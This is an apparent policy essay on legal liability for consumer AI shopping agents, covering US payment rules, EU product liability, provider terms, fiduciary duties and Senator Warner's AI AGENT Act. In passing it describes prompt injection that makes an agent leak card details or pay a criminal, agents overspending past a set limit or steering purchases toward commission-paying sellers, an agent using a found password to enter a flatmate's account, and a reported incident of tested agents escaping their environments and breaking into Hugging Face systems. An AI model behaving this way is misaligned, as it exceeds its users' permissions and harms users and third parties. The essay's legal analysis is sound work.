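Whether a consumer can get her money back depends on how she paid. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects Americans who pay by debit card or bank transfer. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. Those transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

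The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of the regulation, explains the exception in its official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. Under the comment, a consumer is "fully liable" if they give access to someone such as a relative or co-worker and that person goes beyond what they allowed. If the same goes for an AI agent, the bank owes the woman nothing, even if the agent misread the price or broke a clear limit of $600.

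The comment was written with people in mind, and it isn't settled whether an agent counts as a "person". Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. But this uncertainty may not help her much, because either she initiated the payment herself, using the agent as a tool, or the provider initiated it with access she had given. She would need a court to find that her permission covered only hotels of a certain price, and that the exception for shared access doesn't apply.

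FBT Gibbons considers this an unintended gap. The rule's drafters assumed that a consumer either authorised a payment or didn't, and an agent that buys the wrong water filter at twice the price fits neither case well. Goodwin, by contrast, considers it largely settled that the user, not the bank, is responsible. Both expect the user to bear the loss under the present wording.

Disconnecting an agent in the provider's app may not be enough to stop its payments, because the exception ends only when the consumer notifies the bank.

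A stolen session is different. Another CFPB comment treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device through fraud or robbery. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explained that this protects consumers who were tricked into handing over their details. The woman's loss would then be subject to the limits in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*:

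- **Up to $50** if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft.
- **Up to $500** if she takes longer.
- **No limit on later transfers** if she fails to report an unauthorised one within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, provided the bank can show that a report in time would have prevented them.

Suppose a user learns on Monday that a thief controls her agent. The thief spends $300 on Tuesday and $2,400 on Thursday, and she calls the bank on Friday. She owes $50 of the first payment. She also owes $450 of the second if the bank shows that a call by Wednesday would have stopped it. The bank can't charge her more for negligence, such as writing a PIN on the card (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). The card networks often reduce a customer's share to nothing.

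Prompt injection falls between these cases. If hidden text makes the agent reveal her card number and a criminal uses it, she has a good argument that the payment was unauthorised. If the text makes the agent itself pay the criminal, nobody has stolen an access device, and the bank can argue that the payment came from an agent she had given access. The same trick could cost her $50 in the first situation and $2,400 in the second. No court appears to have ruled on this.

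### If she paid by credit card

A credit card gives the user somewhat more protection. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that someone may act on the cardholder's behalf, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

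She can also dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Here the hotel is offering the suite it advertised, so on a fair reading she should lose. If the card issuer sides with her anyway, the hotel has to return the money through a chargeback. Goodwin warns merchants that customers who simply dislike an agent's choice have a reason to claim that the seller didn't deliver as agreed.

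Reshmi Suresh of the payment processor Worldpay makes a similar complaint on behalf of merchants in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. Without a signed record of what the shopper authorised, Suresh argues, a dispute becomes "a coin flip", and card issuers tend to favour the cardholder. Some shoppers will also blame the agent for a purchase they made or wanted. Merchants can often win when a customer merely regrets an order, but fighting each case still costs them money.

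### The card networks' own rules

Card networks set further rules through their contracts with banks and merchants. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. Goodwin explains that a provider of agent payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. Mastercard's public rules for processing transactions did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons compared them.

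Visa's rules also appear to make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to TinyFish, an AI company that publishes a newsletter on agents. Under that rule, the woman in the hotel case would bear the loss as far as Visa is concerned, though she could still claim against a provider that ignored her limit. TinyFish also found no dispute category for agents in either network's public guides, so a customer whose agent misunderstood her has to pick a category meant for something else.

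The networks and technology companies are trying to prevent such disputes with better technical controls. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol rejects a payment that exceeds the limits the consumer set. A protocol from Stripe and OpenAI issues a payment token that works only for one merchant and one total. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records who authorised the agent, what they asked for and what it bought. These controls would have stopped the $2,400 booking if the woman had set a limit of $600, but they provide no way to determine what she meant by "good".

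Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* reports that EMVCo, the technical body owned by the big card networks, published a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September, but that the draft creates no new duties yet. According to Suresh, liability has not shifted so far.

In April, American Express announced that it would protect customers against mistaken purchases by registered AI agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in the company's *The next generation of commerce* cover the full price and other reasonable costs of purchases that differ from what the customer authorised. The customer must first try to return the purchase, and the agent must have sent American Express a verified record of the request. The company described the protection as a future offering and had not yet published a list of registered agents.

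Even when it starts, the woman might get nothing. The company may refuse claims where the request was "subjective or non-verifiable". It gives "best" and "really nice" as examples, and "good hotel" is surely similar. With a recorded limit of $600, she would have a strong claim.

If an agent pays in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, the user could have much less recourse when something goes wrong. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay websites in stablecoins. Payments settle instantly, and neither the buyer nor a bank has a right to reverse them. Users may not notice which payment method their agent has picked, even though it can affect whether they can dispute the charge at all.

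### What she could claim from the provider

If the hotel keeps the money and the bank refuses to help, the provider is the obvious party left. Goodwin regards the provider's liability as the main open question because no statute addresses it directly. Courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist.

With no budget in the request, her claim is weak, since the agent did book a good hotel. With a limit of $600, she could argue that the provider broke its contract by offering a setting that didn't work. The table compares the two versions:

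| | She gave no budget | She set a limit of $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to the hotel | $2,400 | $2,400, unless the hotel could see the limit |
| Refund on a debit card | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Refund on a credit card | Probably nothing | Uncertain, because it depends on apparent authority |
| American Express's planned cover | Probably nothing | The $2,400 and reasonable costs, if the agent is registered |
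| Claim against the provider | Weak | Up to about $1,800, if the provider's terms allow it |

She might also claim that the provider was negligent or that the agent was defective. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects such claims over missing safeguards and warnings. However, American courts are generally reluctant to award damages in negligence or product liability for purely financial loss, so those claims would be stronger if the agent had caused an injury.

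Under a California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants can't escape liability by blaming an AI system that they built, altered or used. This helps a user who sues a provider, but it could also help a bystander who sues the user.

### The EU's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers software, including cloud software, which ends a long argument about whether software is a product. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

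A claimant must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A defect would be hard to prove in an AI agent, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

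None of this gets the woman her $1,800 back, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. If an agent wipes a family's photo collection, the family may have a claim for the cost of restoring it. The directive doesn't cover breaches of privacy either, so if the agent gives a stranger someone's home address, there is no claim under it unless the stranger then hurts somebody or damages something.

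The directive is fairly generous to users harmed by prompt injection. A manufacturer owes no less when a third party's action also contributed to the damage. If an agent was defective because it was too easy to trick, the provider would have to compensate the user in full and could then try to recover the money from the attacker.

Muse reached the EU a few days before the new directive's cut-off date, so the 1985 directive may still govern it. A software update could soon change that, because the new directive's recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the time of the modification, even if the change comes through an update. The new directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business, so a user of an agent like OpenClaw may have no manufacturer to claim from.

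Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, consumers there will find it harder to recover their losses, because a directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until national law does. Courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

### Terms that make the user responsible

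Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does. Such a clause can confirm that the user must deal with the hotel, which the law would probably require anyway. It can also protect Meta from the user's claims even when Meta's own product was at fault, which consumer law may not allow.

Providers also limit what they will pay. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for users outside Europe capped its total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer had paid for the service over the previous year. Someone paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240, so under such terms the woman in Ohio would be $1,560 short even if her $1,800 claim were fully valid.

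American courts often uphold contract clauses that cap a provider's liability, though they may refuse if the clause is grossly unfair or the company was extremely careless. Many consumer contracts also require private arbitration and rule out class actions. Few people will hire a lawyer over a loss as small as a hotel bill, so a provider may never have to defend its cap in court.

No such terms can take away certain rights. Benton notes that a bank can't use an agreement to make a customer pay more for unauthorised transfers than Regulation E allows, and that customers can't sign away their rights under the Act. So a clause in Muse's terms can't weaken the woman's protection against a thief. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that a deal between an AI vendor and a business customer over who pays does "not bind consumers or regulators".

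European consumers are better protected. Under the EU's directive on unfair terms, a standard clause doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. A clause that made users pay for every fault in the provider's software could well be unfair under this test. The directive on digital content and services requires a service to match its description and lets consumers demand a fix or end the contract if it doesn't. It can apply even when consumers provide personal data instead of paying money, which matters for a mostly free product like Muse. The Product Liability Directive bans clauses that exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

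### Ferguson's argument that an agent is a tool

At the Reuters event in September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also objected to language that makes agents sound like people, because he saw it as a way for companies to avoid liability. Zweifel-Keegan reports him saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. The company that runs the agent has to answer for what the agent does.

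Holding a business liable for what its agent does works well when the business builds the agent itself and uses it to deal with customers. The business picks the task, writes the instructions, and can test the system or turn it off, so it shouldn't be able to avoid liability by blaming the software.

The argument is less convincing when a consumer gives the instructions. It depends on the tool having done what it was told, and an agent that breaks a $600 limit has not. The consumer also has very little control. She types one sentence, while the provider trains the model, decides when it asks for confirmation, and may change it overnight. When a car's brakes fail, people don't usually conclude that the driver should pay for the defect because she was using the car. Ferguson himself counts product liability among the existing laws that should apply.

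Calling the agent a tool means the agent itself is not to blame, but it doesn't settle whether the user or the company that makes it is. The description can help providers in some disputes, as it helped Perplexity against Amazon, where the court treated the user as the one who entered the account. A provider could use the same description to argue that the user also made a purchase.

As an FTC commissioner in 2024, Ferguson opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought it wrong to penalise the developer of a general-purpose tool because other people might misuse it, and the FTC later cancelled the order under his leadership. That reasoning fits cases where a user does something wrong with a working product, but it is little help when a user asks for something harmless and the product fails.

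The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR may show how far he wants to take the argument. According to the reports that Zweifel-Keegan cites, it covers incidents in which agents got out of their test environments. In the best-known incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack. No consumer had given those agents a task, so the case for holding the company responsible is much simpler than in a dispute over a hotel. Even where the FTC can act against a provider, consumers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

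### When nobody intended the harm

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at a Senate hearing around the same time that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. He agreed, though, that what agents do isn't independent of the people who create them.

A user might ask her agent to find some old holiday photos. The agent comes across a flatmate's saved password, logs in to the flatmate's account and copies the pictures. Neither the user nor the provider intended this, and the user may not know about it. The agent isn't a person whose intentions count in law. The flatmate's privacy has been violated, but quite possibly nobody has committed the offence of unauthorised access.

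Civil law is a better place to deal with the loss than criminal law. Dropping the criminal requirement of intent would be a mistake, because a user could then face charges for a harmless request. A negligence claim requires a failure to take reasonable care rather than intent, and a provider that lets its agent try any password it finds has arguably failed to take such care. The flatmate would still have to prove what happened, probably from the provider's logs, and show a kind of harm for which the court can award damages.

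### Four ways to divide the loss

Most proposals put the loss on the user or the provider, divide it by fault, or spread it through insurance. *Agentic AI Payments* (Goldberg and Lynham, 2026), a white paper written with the Consumer Bankers Association, examines gaps in the current rules that allow any of these approaches.

Making the user pay is simple and comes closest to how payment law works now. It gives people a reason to set limits and read confirmations, and it protects hotels that did nothing wrong. But even careful users cannot inspect a model for weaknesses, and in the experiments described earlier, people approved many actions they should have questioned. A provider that never pays for mistakes also has less reason to prevent them.

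Making the provider liable would put the cost on the company that can improve the product. The provider also knows how often its agents fail, which no single user does. Providers would object that users could order a luxury suite, change their minds a day later and blame the agent. They might respond by asking for confirmation so often that the agent becomes useless, or by refusing to book hotels. False claims are manageable if there is a reliable record of the request. Constant confirmations or refusals would be a real drawback, although a confirmation before a non-refundable payment of $2,400 seems like something users should want anyway.

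Dividing the loss by fault sounds fairest, but deciding fault case by case is expensive, since working out why a model picked one hotel over another could easily cost more than the room. If the woman gave no budget and the agent didn't ask for one, a court could split the extra $1,800 between her and the provider. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026), a presentation for the payments industry, takes a related approach, drawing on the law of agency and using "intent mandates", records of what the user authorised, to define the limits of the agent's authority.

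Insurance avoids much of that argument. Suppose one purchase in 500 goes wrong and the average loss is $200, roughly the size of a typical Muse purchase. Covering the losses would cost 40 cents per purchase, before administration and fraud. Meta plans to take a cut of transactions, so it could collect the money at the point of sale. The error rate is invented, and nobody outside the companies seems to know the real one. Insurance can make everyone less careful, unless the provider's premium rises with its errors.

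For consumer purchases, it is probably best to divide liability between the provider and the user. The provider should repay losses when its agent goes beyond a recorded instruction, misreads a page or follows instructions written by a stranger, and it can insure against them. The user should bear the result of a vague request if the agent made a reasonable choice and asked before committing to anything expensive. If the agent didn't ask, the provider had the last and easiest chance to prevent the loss, so it makes sense for the provider to pay at least part of it. The woman in Ohio would then get back some of her $1,800 without leaving the hotel to bear the cost of an empty suite.

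Such a scheme would still have to address losses to people outside the contract. American Express's planned protection is for its cardholders, and Suresh notes that it doesn't settle which losses the merchant must bear. It would not help the man who drove to Robb's house at night because Muse had told him to come. His loss was small, but if he had been hurt on the way or at the door, he would have needed something closer to drivers' liability insurance.

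## Whether the agent must serve its user's interests

The woman in Ohio overpaid because her agent made a mistake or because she hadn't told it her budget. A user can also overpay when an agent works as its provider designed it. Suppose a man asks an agent to buy a particular model of running shoes for under $120. Two reliable shops sell them on the same terms, one for $104 and the other for $118. The agent buys the $118 pair because that shop pays the provider a commission.

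### Loyalty, obedience and care

A duty of obedience requires an agent to follow instructions, and this agent did so by buying the right shoes in the right size for less than $120. A duty of care requires competent work, such as checking that the shop is genuine, and the agent may have done that too. A duty of loyalty requires it to put the user's interests ahead of its provider's wherever the instructions leave a choice. The agent broke only this duty, which cost the man $14. In law, someone who owes a duty of loyalty, such as a lawyer or trustee, is a fiduciary.

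An agent's loyalty to its user matters more when its instructions are vague. An agent told to buy one product from one shop has little room to favour anyone, while one told to "book a good hotel" makes almost every choice itself. A loyal agent need not always find the lowest price, since many people would pay a little more to buy from a shop they trust.

A duty of loyalty to users does little to protect other people, because an agent can serve its user while treating others badly. For example, an agent may serve a seller by sending a buyer a false message that helps to close a sale.

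### Where the provider gains from a worse choice

Commissions are the simplest conflict of interest. If Meta's planned cut of Muse purchases were 3% from every seller (an invented rate), Meta would earn $3.12 on the cheaper shoes and $3.54 on the others. The 42-cent difference would give Meta little reason to steer one purchase, although a provider paid this way also earns more whenever people buy more. If only the more expensive shop paid a commission, Meta would earn $3.54 or nothing, and would have a much stronger reason to steer the user to that shop.

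Advertising gives a provider reasons to study its users and to favour advertisers. Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems doesn't cover commissions.

A shop's own agent has the most obvious conflict of interest. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, which buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 it became part of Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Genasci Smith, Wu and King point out in *Designing Loyalty* (2026) that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. Shoppers who distrust it can't count on using another agent, because Amazon may still block those it recognises.

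Surveillance pricing means using personal data to set a price for an individual customer. An agent that can read someone's mail and bank account may know that he has just been paid and needs shoes by Saturday. A shop that learned this, or learned that he would spend up to $120, could charge him $119. A loyal agent would therefore keep his limit private while comparing prices. Some payment systems make this harder because they send the seller a signed spending limit, though the agent could wait to send it until the shop has quoted a price.

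Whether a consumer agent helps or hurts its user on price depends largely on whom it serves. Ben Winters argues against consumer agents in the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* (October 2026). He calls them "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing" because they get more data, trust and access, and carry even less responsibility. But the same abilities could also help the shopper. *Privacy and prices* (2026), a blog post, suggests training an agent to impersonate a customer who isn't willing to pay much.

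Winters's argument is about incentives, and nobody seems to have published measurements of how often the agents now on sale steer purchases towards sellers that pay the agents' providers. Researchers could send an agent the same request many times and compare its choices with the best offers available. But to tell favouritism from poor shopping, they would also need to know which sellers pay, and providers have little reason to publish that.

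### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith, Wu and King wrote their brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). They want the law to treat both developers, who train the underlying models, and deployers, who offer the agents to users, as fiduciaries. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Users give agents authority to act for them, along with broad access to personal data.
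2. The companies behind the agents have commercial interests that can diverge from the users'.
3. Users often can't tell when this affects a decision, because they don't see the options the agent rejected or how it chose.
4. Disclosure alone isn't enough. It helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to assess it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike the terms.
5. The law already requires loyalty from people in similar positions, such as lawyers.
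6. The software can't owe the duty or pay for breaking it, so the companies must.
7. Courts are unlikely to impose the duty by themselves, since the law of agency requires the user to control the agent directly, and users don't control these companies. Legislators or regulators must therefore create it.

The evidence on confirmations supports the fourth step, because people who skim a permission request will probably skim a notice about commissions too. The fifth is easier to dispute, because consumers deal every day with salespeople who owe them no loyalty, and most know it. But an agent is more like a lawyer than a salesperson in one important respect, because it acts in the user's name and spends the user's money.

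The proposed duty would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees. Companies could not let the agent steer users towards the company's products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data the agent collects only to carry out instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's explicit consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

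Genasci Smith and colleagues describe the proposal as narrow. The duty would apply only while an agent acts with delegated authority and within the scope of that authority. They model this limit on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes companies fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. They would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist. That is politically sensible, but it would at first leave out shopping agents, including Amazon's, which is the brief's main example.

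They also doubt that private lawsuits could enforce the duty. The man who overpaid $14 for shoes doesn't know it, and he wouldn't sue over that amount if he did. They want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including large financial losses and cases where an agent causes harm by departing from its instructions.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a law that contains much of this. It builds on his ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019, which would let people appoint a third party to manage their social media settings, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the official record of the bill, lists Warner as its only sponsor and shows that it went to the Commerce Committee. The committee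 does not appear to have acted on it since. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

The details and quotations below come from the June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the introduced bill the same way on all the main points.

The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, including shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services. Amazon would almost certainly qualify, but a small hotel's booking site would not. A popular chatbot might have to admit competitors' agents too.

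The right of delegation would let every user of a large platform appoint one or more custodial user agents to shop, post, change settings and manage other interactions "on the same terms as a user". A custodial user agent is software that the user has expressly authorised to act on the platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". An agent would get no more access than its user. Goodman (2026), discussed below, compares such rules to a 1968 decision that required American telephone monopolies to let customers attach their own equipment to the network.

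The bill would require platforms to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to offer competitors equivalent access. Platforms could charge for unusually heavy traffic, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user, so it is unclear how the bill would apply to an agent like Comet's.

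**Duties.** The draft's duties include loyalty, obedience and care:

| The agent must | An example of a breach |
|---|---|
| Not benefit itself at the user's expense | Paying $118 to earn a commission when the same shoes cost $104 |
| Not cause the user harm that it could reasonably foresee | Giving card details to a shop that shows clear signs of fraud |
| Follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations | Spending $140 when the limit was $120 |
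| Act with the care of a prudent person | Ordering the wrong size without checking the size chart |
| Protect the user's data and use it only for the service | Using the contents of a mailbox to target advertising |
| Keep real-time records and show them on request | Refusing to tell the user what it bought last month |
| Not pass on its authority without specific permission | Letting another company's agent make the payment |

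The loyalty duty forbids actions that "benefit the custodial user agent", but it is the provider, not the software, that benefits from a commission. A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, since it would otherwise achieve very little, but naming the provider would remove the doubt.

Providers could not escape these duties through a contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". This rule is stricter than the Stanford proposal, which would let users agree to other uses of their data. It would stop providers from relying on the consent of users who click a button without reading the terms, but it would also stop a well-informed user from accepting targeted advertising in return for a free agent.

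**Records and revocation.** Users could ask for the agent's records unless they had told it to delete them. But the duty to keep records covers only the agent's actions, so the record might show the $118 purchase but not the $104 offer the agent passed over. The FTC would have to give users an easy way to withdraw an agent's authority, and the platform would have to be told promptly. Disconnecting an agent in the provider's app could then also stop it at the platform, which isn't guaranteed today. The draft doesn't generally require the provider to erase data the agent has already collected.

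**Registration.** A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents used the interfaces, and could lose its registration for breaking the duties. The FTC could let providers self-certify and would have 180 days to evaluate each registration, so an agent could apparently start work before anyone had checked it. Someone who runs an agent only for their own use, as Summer Yue did with OpenClaw, also counts as a provider and would have to register.

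The FTC could recognise independent certifiers that set standards and assess agents periodically. A certified provider would be presumed to comply, though others could rebut that presumption with evidence. No certifier would be allowed to get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. But a certifier could still get all its revenue from the industry, which would give it its own conflict of interest because it would depend on the companies it assesses.

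**Technical standards.** The draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, 180 days to identify or develop standards for limited and revocable credentials, proof of an agent's identity, real-time revocation and auditable records. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft doesn't require providers to adopt the standards for delegation. They propose making compliance a condition of registration.

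Under the draft, the FTC could seek penalties and would count each affected user as a separate violation. Users could complain to the FTC but would gain no new right to sue.

### Objections to the bill

Nobody can yet reliably check whether an agent is loyal. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that a model's written reasoning is not a dependable account of why it acted. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them. An agent also has to work out what its user wants, and because people rarely spell out how they weigh price against quality, status and ethics, an honest mistake about those preferences can look just like favouritism.

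Goodman doesn't think this is fatal, because government can push companies and researchers to develop auditing methods. A regulator could also learn a good deal without understanding the model's reasoning. Although one expensive pair of shoes proves little, it would be strong evidence if the agent chose sellers that pay commissions over cheaper equivalents across thousands of purchases. The regulator would have to know which sellers pay, so the bill would work better if it included the Stanford proposal's duty to disclose commissions.

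Goodman is more worried about the regulator. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies. An FTC under political pressure might register or remove providers for the wrong reasons, and the bill has no obvious remedy for that.

Davis Wright Tremaine objects that the bill doesn't allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent goes wrong. The draft only asks a group of agencies for proposals on harm to businesses and the government, not consumers. The ban on waivers would help a little, since a provider could not use its terms to excuse an agent from following instructions. State law would also still apply unless it conflicted with the Act. But the woman in Ohio still wouldn't know who owes her $1,800. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, plans a separate bill on liability, according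 to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but it is aimed at attacks by agents rather than mistakes like a bad hotel booking.

Davis Wright Tremaine warns, in light of the attack on Hugging Face, that forcing platforms to admit agents could also give attackers more ways in. The draft addresses this risk by having platforms set security standards for agents and allowing them to refuse agents that fail. The provider would then have 14 days to fix the problem, and the platform could keep the agent out during that time. The FTC could overrule the refusal only if it was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the platform's evidence. An official interface may also be safer than letting agents log in as their users. But a flaw in the interface could affect every user who has delegated access, and the long period for evaluating new agents makes this worse.

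The data rules could make it hard to fund an agent through advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine expects providers to turn to subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Sen. Mark Warner's office leaves room for advertising that doesn't depend on tracking users, and possibly for affiliate links, as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests above the consumer's. The bill's text mentions only fees charged to users, so providers would have to rely on the FTC to accept other sources of revenue. Some free agents might disappear or get worse, which would most affect people who can't afford a subscription. But users also lose money if a free agent regularly overpays by $14.

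Davis Wright Tremaine also predicts that sellers will try to influence agents directly once advertising to people works less well. Regulators may find it hard to distinguish ordinary marketing, such as a product page written to appeal to an agent, from prompt injection, such as a page that tricks the agent into an unauthorised purchase.

Existing law may already be enough, as FTC chair Andrew Ferguson believes for now. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing connections that affect a recommendation's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that the FTC's 2024 cases against AI companies were about false marketing. DoNotPay, for example, had exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do. A provider that never promises loyalty is harder to accuse of deception, although the FTC could argue that secretly steering users is unfair.

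Pricing shows what these powers can and cannot do. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies may break the law if they don't tell consumers how personal data affects a price. But Novak (2026) reported in *Trump’s FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing ‘Personalized Pricing’* that Ferguson acknowledged the FTC lacks the authority to ban using personal data to set prices "in all circumstances". States have begun to go further. Legislators introduced more than 40 bills on surveillance and dynamic pricing in 2026, and Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey passed laws, according to a briefing by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. These laws differ in what they prohibit, and they regulate sellers' prices more than an agent's choice of seller.

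Competition could also reward loyal agents. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* predicts that no one will trust an agent that doesn't have their best interests at heart. But users can abandon an agent for disloyalty only if they notice it. According to *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, consumers lacked dedicated help long before AI agents existed. In the 1930s Congress strengthened the unions that help workers and the stockbrokers who help investors, but it created no comparable helpers for consumers.

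Europe has rules that overlap with parts of the bill. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products and requires them to open some of their systems to competitors. Goodman notes that the second requirement has been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans companies from misleading shoppers by leaving out important information, and the competition authority can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Hiding a commission could break that rule if knowing about it would have changed the shopper's decision. A provider that clearly disclosed the commission would probably comply, even if its agent still chose the $118 shoes.

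## How providers justify giving an agent control of personal accounts

Even an agent that always puts its user first can make a mistake or fall for a trick, so providers need a reason for letting it into someone's accounts at all. They give their reasons in launch posts, help pages and system cards, which are companies' reports on a model's safety tests. They rarely set them out as arguments, but most come down to one of these:

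| Reason | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The user chose it | The user knew the risks, could have given less access, and was the only person at risk |
| The benefit is large | People gain more than they lose, and a more limited agent couldn't give them most of the same benefit |
| People already share passwords with less safe helpers | The agent is safer than the helper it replaces |
| Gradual release teaches what tests can't | The company learns from failures and fixes them, and the people who suffer the failures agreed to take part |
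| Several safeguards together make the risk acceptable | The safeguards catch different failures, and someone has decided how much risk is acceptable |

### The user chose it

Meta promises that each person "stays in control" of their Muse. OpenAI told users of ChatGPT Work, "You decide what it can access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. People are entitled to take risks with their own property, so an adult who understands what an agent might do with her mailbox may give it access.

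Pressing "allow" doesn't show that a user understands the risk, and users can't weigh a risk that nobody has described to them. A surgeon tells a patient roughly how often an operation goes wrong, whereas Meta's help page warns that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", as Grantham-Philips noted. That is true of almost any software, so it doesn't help users decide whether to connect a bank account.

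OpenAI has been somewhat more specific. In February 2026 it introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for potentially dangerous steps and a more restrictive Lockdown Mode, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The label doesn't indicate how dangerous a step is. OpenAI also advised users of Atlas, its former browser, to limit the agent's access to sensitive accounts where possible (eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*). That is good advice, but following it with a Muse or a dot means giving up much of what makes the product useful.

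### The benefit is large

At the launch, Meta suggested that Muse could sell a car for more, lower a bill or adjust a training plan as someone's life changes. Sam Altman described a dot as "like an AI helper that always has your back", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. These are predictions, and Meta could have tested the one about car sales by letting only some sellers use Muse and comparing the prices they got with everyone else's. Its launch post doesn't mention such a trial.

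There is better evidence that people want agents. About 2.5 million people use Muse each day. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), Yang, Yonack and colleagues, most of them at Perplexity, found that 55% of requests to Comet's agent were for personal purposes. Even Matt Robb went on to test Grok Bot after the trouble with his keyboard. But people can use an agent every day without being better off, for instance if it regularly overpays and they never notice.

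The potential benefit is greatest for people who find ordinary websites hard to use. Someone who is blind, or whose hands shake, could replace dozens of clicks with one spoken request. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant with a visual impairment who asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water. The agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning that the others had different flavours or better ratings. The researchers then built an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. Blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with this agent than with others, including Operator, and made choices that better matched their preferences.

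There is evidence that agents can help disabled people, but the agent that helped most left more decisions to them. Comparable evidence for older users is hard to find. Older users may gain a lot from an agent that fills in forms, but those who struggle with a website may also struggle to check what an agent did there.

### People already trust less safe helpers

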